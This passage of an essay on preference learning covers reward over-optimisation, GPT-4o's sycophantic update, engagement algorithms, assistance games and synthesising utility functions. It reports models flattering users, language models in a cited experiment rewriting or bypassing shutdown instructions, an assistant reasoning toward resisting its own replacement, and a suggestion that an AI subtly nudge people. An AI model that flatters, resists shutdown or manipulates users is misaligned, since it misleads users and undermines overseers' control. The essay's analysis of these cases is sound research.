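where α and β depend on the small model and its data. The distance d measures how far the selection moves the replies away from what the language model would normally write, and equals √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Replies to choose from | Distance d | True score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
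| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of 148 replies gives a better result than choosing the best of six, but choosing the best of 60,000 gives a worse result than either. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on data for up to 1,000 replies, then checked that it still held for up to 60,000.

Random error explains part of this. Suppose a small model's score is the true score plus a random error that varies just as much as the true score. A reply that scores 4 points above average will, on average, be only 2 points better than average, because high-scoring replies tend to have errors in their favor. Such errors make the gains smaller than they look, but Gao and colleagues point out that random errors can't make the true score fall, so the small models must also make other mistakes, which matter more as the replies become more unusual.

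Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The smaller models in that study relied more heavily on simple features such as length. If people often prefer the longer of two replies, a model trained on their choices may keep making its replies longer.

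More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They found that the best achievable true score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises that square root by only about 40%. The exact curve is uncertain because the plain logarithm fits some of their results almost equally well, but growth proportional to the number of comparisons, or even to its square root, fits much worse. They used a model in place of people and left human preferences for future work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

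In these experiments, Gao's large reward model had a complete, consistent and transitive ranking of all possible replies. Over-optimisation happened even though the ranking had the properties that critics say people's preferences lack. Over-optimisation in a real system therefore doesn't prove that people's preferences are ill-defined.

### Flattery, memory and engagement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

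In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had trained a model update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

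This looks like over-optimisation with real people, because ratings that are usually informative became harmful when OpenAI gave them more weight. But the company changed several things at once, and the explanation is its own account of its mistake, so the case doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a problem that could develop in the same way. Each participant compared a reply that used stored facts about them with one that didn't. When the researchers told the model to use these facts wherever it could, participants preferred the reply without them by 49% to 35%. With ordinary instructions, the two replies were about even, at 42% and 39%.

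Companies often use automatic judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. The judges in this study favored the personal replies considerably more than the users did, so a company that trained against them would probably make its model more personal than its users want. On the pairs where people had a strong preference, a language model acting as judge matched their choice 60% of the time, and existing reward models did so 59% of the time. A new reward model trained on the participants' own comparisons reached 73%, so at least some of the error was fixable.

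Social media companies have long optimised for behaviour instead of ratings. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for likely engagement with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm showed users more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to those in the chronological feed.

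The algorithm was giving people what they wanted if we take clicks and replies as revealed preferences, but not according to the people themselves. Milli and colleagues also ranked posts by what users said they wanted, which reduced the anger and hostility but may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. Someone might want such posts in the moment and still think they are bad for her, so asking people doesn't completely settle the matter either.

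### Systems that change what they measure

All these systems treat a preference as something that exists before they measure it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this assumption hides the systems' effect on their users. They cite experiments in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. They also describe asking as an intervention, since the form of a question affects the answer. A program that asks the tenant every evening whether she would prefer fish may help create the preference it records.

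Suppose the tenant has no strong preference between fish and pasta, and an app that plans her dinners predicts her choice correctly 55% of the time. The app keeps suggesting fish, she gets used to it, and after six months the app is right 90% of the time. The app could have learned her tastes, or it could have changed them to match its predictions. Anyone who assumes that her tastes are fixed will conclude that it learned them. To find out which happened, somebody would have to compare her with similar people who got random suggestions.

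Kanwal and Tran cite one experiment of roughly this kind, in which researchers added simple software agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation between particular pairs, and cooperation increased across the network. This shows that even crude programs can change how people behave towards each other, although people can cooperate more without their preferences changing. Much of Kanwal and Tran's other evidence comes from psychology and from research on tools and media in general. They also give a plausible illustration, but no measurement, of YouTube's recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend.

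Changing people's preferences is not always harmful. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns do so on purpose. A listener who discovers a composer through an app's recommendation may be glad of it for the rest of her life. But a reward model that scores only satisfaction can't distinguish her from someone who has become dependent on the app, because both will give it high ratings.

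### Is the model, the data or the concept at fault?

There are at least three possible explanations for why one version of GPT-4o flattered users. The reward model may have been a poor fit to good evidence of what users wanted. The evidence itself may have been poor, because a thumbs-up records how someone feels at that moment. Or perhaps many users want both praise and honesty, and there is no fact about which they want more. Any of these would produce a model that people rate highly and then complain about.

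The figures on agreement are just as hard to interpret. The people who judged the same pairs of replies again after three days favoured the same reply 68% of the time. We would expect this figure if they had a definite preference about every pair but picked the wrong reply 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. We would get the same figure if they had a firm preference about only 36% of the pairs and chose at random for the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Better data would reveal what they want in the first case, but not for most pairs in the second, because they would have no preference about those pairs.

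Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because under both, all three answers would match for 52% of the pairs. If people were asked ten times, those with definite preferences and occasional slips would give identical answers for about 11% of the pairs, while those who choose at random on most pairs would do so for about 36%. For this test to work, people must forget their earlier answers each time, and the questions must not change their preferences.

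## What each position implies for the design of systems

If a letting agency has a program that predicts the tenant's answers as well as her friend does, the agency still has to decide what the program should do with its predictions. Designers who accept the computability argument can try to use what the program has learned about people. Designers who doubt that the tenant ranks the flats need a system that can help her without a ranking.

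### Small tasks and large ones

Both groups can accept a program that recommends music. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Shah separated two projects that share the name "value learning". Narrow value learning uses examples, comparisons or corrections to teach a system a task that someone already has in mind, such as recommending films. Ambitious value learning looks for the values that should guide a system acting on a large scale. This would require deciding whether a huge population is better than a smaller, happier one, and what to do about options of infinite value. Shah was pessimistic about any plan that required answers to such questions before anyone built human-level AI.

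Shlegeris thought it might be a good idea to learn a utility function for someone's taste in films, or to use value learning in an AI receptionist, but he called modelling human preferences in general this way "really dumb and bad". He expected human-level AI to share people's strengths and weaknesses, and so to be better at recommending bands than at answering hard philosophical questions about someone's preferences.

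Mistakes in small tasks also do less harm and are easier to correct. A bad song recommendation wastes three minutes of the listener's time, and when she skips the song, the program gets useful data. A system that plans a country's housing has few chances to correct a mistake, and nobody can observe how people would have lived under a different plan.

For large tasks, Shlegeris saw two attractive options. One is to convince everyone not to use AI for tasks that require understanding large-scale human preferences. The other is to give a powerful system tasks that it can do well only by using its understanding of people. His example was alignment researcher Paul Christiano's work on systems that answer questions as humans would, but faster and far more cheaply, with the human standard implicit in the answers.

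He doubted that the world would manage to avoid the dangerous uses. One difficulty is that small tasks add up to large ones. A program that sets the rent in one building does a narrow job, but if 10,000 landlords use it, it largely determines what housing costs in the city, even though no landlord made a large-scale decision.

### From what people would say to what a system should do

The second option relies on one of Shah's bridging assumptions from "is" to "ought", such as that systems should do whatever people say they should. Without such an assumption, the agency may know that the tenant would say it ought to offer her B, but not know whether it ought to do so.

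Designers could ask people which of their answers to trust, but Perry noticed that this still requires an assumption. If the tenant says, "Ignore what I say when I'm tired," the agency has learned one more fact about what she says, and it still has to assume that this remark outranks the others. If designers disregard some people's answers altogether, they need a moral assumption about whose answers count.

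Shlegeris was glad to start from predicted answers, but he thought they could lead to a bad plan for a city. Suppose a system can predict exactly how residents would rate any plan out of ten. It considers thousands of plans, including these two:

| Plan | Rating residents give after reading about it | Rating they would give after living there |
|---|---|---|
| A modest plan, plainly described | 7 | 7 |
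| A striking plan, attractively described | 9 | 4 |

The system picks the striking plan. It predicts perfectly, but it predicts only how residents react to a description. Considering more plans makes this worse, because a wider search is more likely to turn up a plan that looks much better than it is. Reward models fail in much the same way when a language model optimises hard against them.

Planners could let residents walk through a simulation, or ask them the same question in several ways. Both would probably help a good deal, but somebody has to choose which simulation is fair and which wording is neutral, so the residents' answers partly reflect those choices.

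### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Jessica Taylor thinks it would be hard to give a very capable AI the goal of serving someone else's values. One of her reasons is that the meaning of words like "my" depends on who holds the goal. If Alice wants "good food in my stomach" and Bob adopts that goal unchanged, he will fill his own stomach. To serve Alice, he has to translate it into a goal about her. Taylor thinks nobody has worked out a general theory of such translation, especially for an AI whose concepts differ from ours.

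One of her readers replied that language models already have a very good understanding of human values as people express them. Training therefore only has to prioritize concepts a model has already learned, and existing methods do this reasonably well. The reader also thought that any serious AI would understand that Alice and Bob have different stomachs, since hardly any humans struggle with this.

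Taylor answered that this was a case of an AI that "knows but does not care". Bob may understand exactly what Alice wants and still eat the food himself. The difficulty is making the system's own goal refer to what Alice wants, and having a part that can describe her wants doesn't achieve this.

Another reply was that if the model has the information, designers should be able to target that information in training. Researchers often can't define a concept but can still train a model on a broad task that requires it, then specialise the model. Taylor had pointed out that trainers have no record of human values to check answers against, so she asked what task would reward a system for giving its true estimate of them.

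Taylor's critic proposed collecting many human judgements and training a model to predict them. The critic added that humans have included both Jains, who try to avoid harming any living thing, and the armies of Genghis Khan, which suggests that upbringing supplies much of what people value. Taylor accepted that predicting judgements is a reasonable training task if "human values" means what people would say about their values. But people misreport what they want, and she thought they would have good reason not to let an AI that optimises for their approval control the future.

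The critics are right that ignorance of human values is no longer the main obstacle, at least for values that people put into words. But their proposed dataset gives a model definite correct answers only if judgements are the target, which Shah also assumes. That assumption is fairly safe for a tenant who has visited a flat and thought it over, but much less safe for the city.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems don't always follow clear instructions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and carried on. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in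 the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's messages. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, so their resistance doesn't prove that they were indifferent to what people wanted.

Taylor was not very worried about language models. She thought they roughly imitate human ways of pursuing goals, and that methods like Christiano's would basically work for them. Her argument concerned systems with their own concepts and long-term goals. The shutdown results came later, from language models, so they count a little against both her optimism and her critics'.

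Another reader suggested avoiding most of the problem by building an AI that does what its users mean and checks with them when the stakes are high or the meaning is unclear. Users could then correct it as they went along, without defining their values in advance. This is sensible if the system recognises when it should check.

### Systems that stay uncertain

Assistance games describe mathematically when a system has reason to check with a person. In the standard version, the person and the system share one utility function, but only the person knows it at the start. The system tries to maximise that function while learning about it from the person's behaviour.

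Suppose the agency's program has found a flat and can sign the lease, do nothing or ask the tenant. The flat is worth either 10 or −6 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the program asks, she accepts or refuses, but she may get it wrong. The expected value to her is:

| Probability that the flat is good | Sign at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
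| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the flat has a 50% chance of being good, asking her is clearly better because she will usually turn down a bad one. If the chance is 95% and she errs 10% of the time, asking is worse because she is more likely to refuse a good flat by mistake than to correctly refuse a bad one.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this, building on work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the person never errs, asking is never worse than acting. If she sometimes errs, a system that is certain of her utility function has no reason to ask, even if it is wrong. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned from 30 comparisons containing errors never deferred to the person when it kept only its best guess about her utility. If questions burden the person, a system that is certain won't ask even someone who never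 errs.

So designers have a reason to build systems that keep track of their uncertainty. But the uncertainty may not last. As the program learns about the tenant, it moves from the top row of the table towards the bottom, and its reason to ask disappears. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Shlegeris described another way the design could fail. The agency might want to replace its program, which gives more weight to what the tenant does, with one that gives more weight to what she says. By the old program's method, the new one will often choose the wrong flat for her, so the old program has a reason to resist replacement, however uncertain it is between utility functions. It is uncertain about what she wants but not about how to find out. This matters because behaviour alone can't correct a wrong assumption about how a person's goals lead to her actions.

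Shah agreed that a system playing such a game perfectly over a long period would prefer to stay in charge. He was less sure that this applied to real systems, and found it unclear what it would mean for a system to have as its final goal whatever its own learning process would eventually conclude. The objection is sound for the mathematical model but weaker for a program that answers one request at a time and never evaluates its own replacement.

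Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority. The system would compare actions first by whether they obey it and consider the task only to break ties. Debreu's imaginary consumer ranks bundles of goods in the same way, and ordinary utility numbers can't always represent such rankings. But under strict priority, the system would have to choose a plan with a one-in-a-million better chance of obeying a shutdown order over a plan that gets the whole task done. Designers would probably need to set a threshold below which differences count as ties.

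### Building a utility function from fragments

Assistance games assume that a person has a utility function to find. Stuart Armstrong doubts this but would build one for the person anyway. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he starts from "partial preferences", which are judgements people make within a mental model of a small part of the world. For example, someone going to the cinema may prefer to take a friend. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else.

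Armstrong places preferences in these mental models because researchers can't identify them from behaviour. He acknowledges that placing them there is itself a normative assumption. Researchers would then have to work out what a pattern of brain activity refers to, and he thinks they could test their answer. If a pattern labelled as hunger predicts that people will have sex rather than eat, the label is wrong.

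Armstrong then combines the fragments. By default, he gives each preference about the world a weight, puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about preferences can change the weights. For example, a person may want cake now and also want to be thin, and the default doesn't favour either. If she also wants her long-term wishes to take priority in such conflicts, the process gives more weight to being thin.

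Armstrong gives the example of someone with conflicting preferences about smiling. She thinks a world of 100 people is better the more of them smile, but finds it creepy when almost everyone smiles all the time. Her first preference adds 2 points for each person who smiles, and her second subtracts 2 points for each one beyond the 94th.

To put the preferences on a common scale, he divides each by the gap between its best and average scores over all 101 possible worlds. That gap is 100 for the first preference but only about 0.42 for the second, because few worlds are creepy. After scaling, each extra smile adds 0.02, but each one beyond the 94th also subtracts about 4.8. If both preferences have equal weight, the best world has 94 people smiling.

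This looks like a reasonable compromise, but it can depend on the scale, which Armstrong says he chose somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose creepiness has only 1% of the weight of smiling, and compare his scale with one that uses the gap between the best and worst scores:

| Scale | Gain from an extra smile | Loss from a smile beyond the 94th | Best number of smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus average | 0.02 | 0.048 | 94 |
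| Best minus worst | 0.01 | 0.0017 | 100 |

She has said nothing that favours one scale over the other. Armstrong could reply that a proper synthesis would take into account why she likes smiles, perhaps because they show that people are happy, and why she finds universal smiling creepy, perhaps because something must be forcing it. A difference of six smiles is not a disaster, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he wants an adequate result, not an ideal one. He also said that if small changes to the method led to disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach.

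The tenant's case is more troubling because a small change in the scoring method could change where she lives. If a flat gets 3 points for coming first on rent, quiet or light, 2 for second and 1 for third, then A, B and C all get 6 points. A wins if rent gets slightly more weight than the other two, and B wins if quiet does.

Adding preferences together can also let one mistaken preference decide the result. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a thousand weak preferences, one of which mistakenly gives an enormous score to a world full of paperclips. The total would then favour paperclips, even if the other 999 are sensible. Armstrong agreed, and thought it would be better to give most influence to whichever preference is least satisfied.

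People may also reject the preferences a machine synthesizes for them. Armstrong expects that if a machine announced someone's true preferences, the person would almost inevitably say no. He suggested involving people in the construction, and added that we might even want the AI to nudge people subtly towards the result if it seemed safe. A reader objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less and resist it more. That worry is justified, because the person's objection is one of the few checks on whether the synthesis has gone wrong.

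### Leaving the gaps in

Designers could instead accept that some options can't be ranked. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a rater has to choose between answers she can't compare, her choices look irrational, because she may choose differently when she sees the same answers again.

In an assistance game, this has the unpleasant consequence that the program may stop consulting the tenant precisely where she has no settled preference. If she can't compare the flat with her current home, she may accept or refuse it at random, which the program would record as a 50% error rate. At a 50% chance that the flat is good, asking her is worth 1 and signing at once is worth 2, so the program would sign without asking.

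Their alternative is to give her several utility functions. Suppose one scores flats for rent and the other for quiet:

| Flat | Rent | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 7 |
| F | 3 | 2 |

The program drops F, which is worse than both A and D on every score, and offers A and D without ranking them. To give a single answer, it would need a weight for each score. A weight above one half on rent favours A, and a weight below one half favours D, so a tenant whose priorities shift a little from day to day would keep changing her mind.

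The program may rule out very few flats. If 20 flats differ on ten unrelated points, a given flat has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all ten, so the program would usually have to show her all 20. The full list accurately reflects what she hasn't decided, but she wanted help deciding.

Incomplete preferences can also lead a person into a series of choices that leaves them worse off. The tenant has A and accepts a swap for D, since she doesn't prefer either. Later she accepts a swap back to A at £20 more rent, because she can't compare that with D either, and ends up with her old flat on worse terms. A program could prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up, but its advice would then depend on the order in which flats came up.

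Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that this dependence on order is a reason to prefer utility functions, because without one, preferences drift under the influence of chance events. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues instead that rational agents don't need one ranking of everything, and that designers can build useful tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. Some dependence on order seems a minor drawback in a program that helps with one move, but it would matter more in a system that made decisions for decades.

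The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that the options in hard choices are often "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. If A and D were equal, taking £5 off D's rent would make D better, so if the tenant still can't choose after the discount, they were not equal. Chang proposes that an AI should recognise such choices and leave them to a person, who can settle them by committing to one option. On this view, the tenant's commitment to D doesn't reveal a preference that the program missed.

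This gives the tenant a real role in the decision, but the approach doesn't work in every case. A patient in a coma can't commit to anything, and a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour can't refer every hard one to a person. The program would also have to distinguish hard choices from those the tenant could settle by viewing the properties.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, negotiated and agreed on by the people they affect. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. A good letting agent works in a similar way. He doesn't need the tenant's complete ranking to know that he should tell her flat A is damp and shouldn't steer her towards the flat that pays him the highest commission. Learning a reward function would remain suitable for narrow tasks in which people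 are willing to trade their values off against each other.

Under such norms, the agency's program could tell the tenant that her three comparisons form a loop, explain that each flat wins on a different point, and ask whether one point matters more to her. It wouldn't have to decide which of her judgements was a mistake. The proposal also allows different systems to follow different norms. A program that advises tenants could reasonably follow different norms from one that advises landlords, so nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences into one total.

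However, norms are imprecise too. An agent following the norm "Act in the client's interest" must still work out what her interest is, which raises the same question about preferences. Some norms avoid this problem, such as the duty to disclose damp, because anyone can check whether the program disclosed it. But those norms mostly rule out bad conduct and don't determine which flat the program should recommend.

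Agreement is also difficult. Landlords may have more time and money to negotiate than tenants do, and future tenants cannot take part. *Beyond Preferences* favours methods based on agreement because they respect people who disagree, but an agreement between unequal parties can be unfair to the weaker one. Professions such as medicine and law have long faced these problems, and their codes, though imperfect and disputed, still prevent a great deal of harm. This is a fairly good argument for trying similar codes for AI systems in familiar roles, but a weaker one for roles that no human has held.

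### Beyond human experience

A program that learns to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary may fail when given 33, even though there is a correct answer, 100001, that a better program would find. One of Armstrong's critics used this example to explain what it means to go beyond the training data. With preferences, there may be no correct answer to find.

The critic also considered the word "healthy". At present, a person who wants to stay healthy and a person who wants her organs to stay as they are will usually choose the same treatments. If surgeons could replace every organ with a better machine, the first might accept and the second would refuse. A program that had learned from today's choices couldn't tell which person it was serving, and someone who had never thought about the difference might not know which of the two she wanted.

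As a remedy, another participant in that discussion proposed that the system find every reasonable way to extend what it had learned, invent cases on which the extensions disagree, and ask people about those cases. This should work well for organs, since people can imagine the operation and think about it. The critic didn't trust people's answers about the far future, because people contradict themselves on that subject and haven't had nearly enough time to think about it.

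Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last of these is really hard to deal with. In one of his examples, an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, and citizens have to decide whether this is tyranny, which they should resist, or democratic politics, which they should endure until the next election. The situation has features of both. Citizens have no existing preference about this exact situation, and what they hear first may influence the one they form.

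His stranger example is a race of beings bred to be slaves. They want very strongly to be slaves, although they don't particularly enjoy it. People object to slavery largely because it forces people to live against their will, but nobody is forcing these beings. People also think that what someone wants is usually connected to what she enjoys, and here that connection is almost absent. A system that copied human judgement would copy people's confusion about such cases, even if it simulated the tenant's friend perfectly. It would get different answers from different people, and perhaps from the same person on different days.

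Armstrong concludes that we shouldn't go so far from ordinary life that our moral categories break down, because a terrible outcome seems more likely there than a wonderful one. He doesn't object to dramatic change itself. *Star Trek*, for example, has starships and aliens, but its writers made it for us, and its characters face choices we understand. In his synthesis, he would also give less weight to a person's preferences about extreme situations, however sure of them she is.

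This caution is reasonable, but it requires someone to notice when the categories are failing. Armstrong warns elsewhere that the change may be gradual. People might replace one organ at a time, or hand over one kind of decision at a time, without any step looking different from the one before. A rule against leaving familiar situations is hard to apply when there is no visible boundary, as with the coffee drinker's 1,000 cups.

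Shah was more inclined to postpone the hardest questions. He was relatively optimistic that researchers could build AI systems without answering these questions first, and that humans and AI systems could then work on them together in what the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord call a "long reflection". But some questions may need answers sooner. If a company creates a million willing slaves before the reflection is over, people will have to decide how to treat them without its conclusions.
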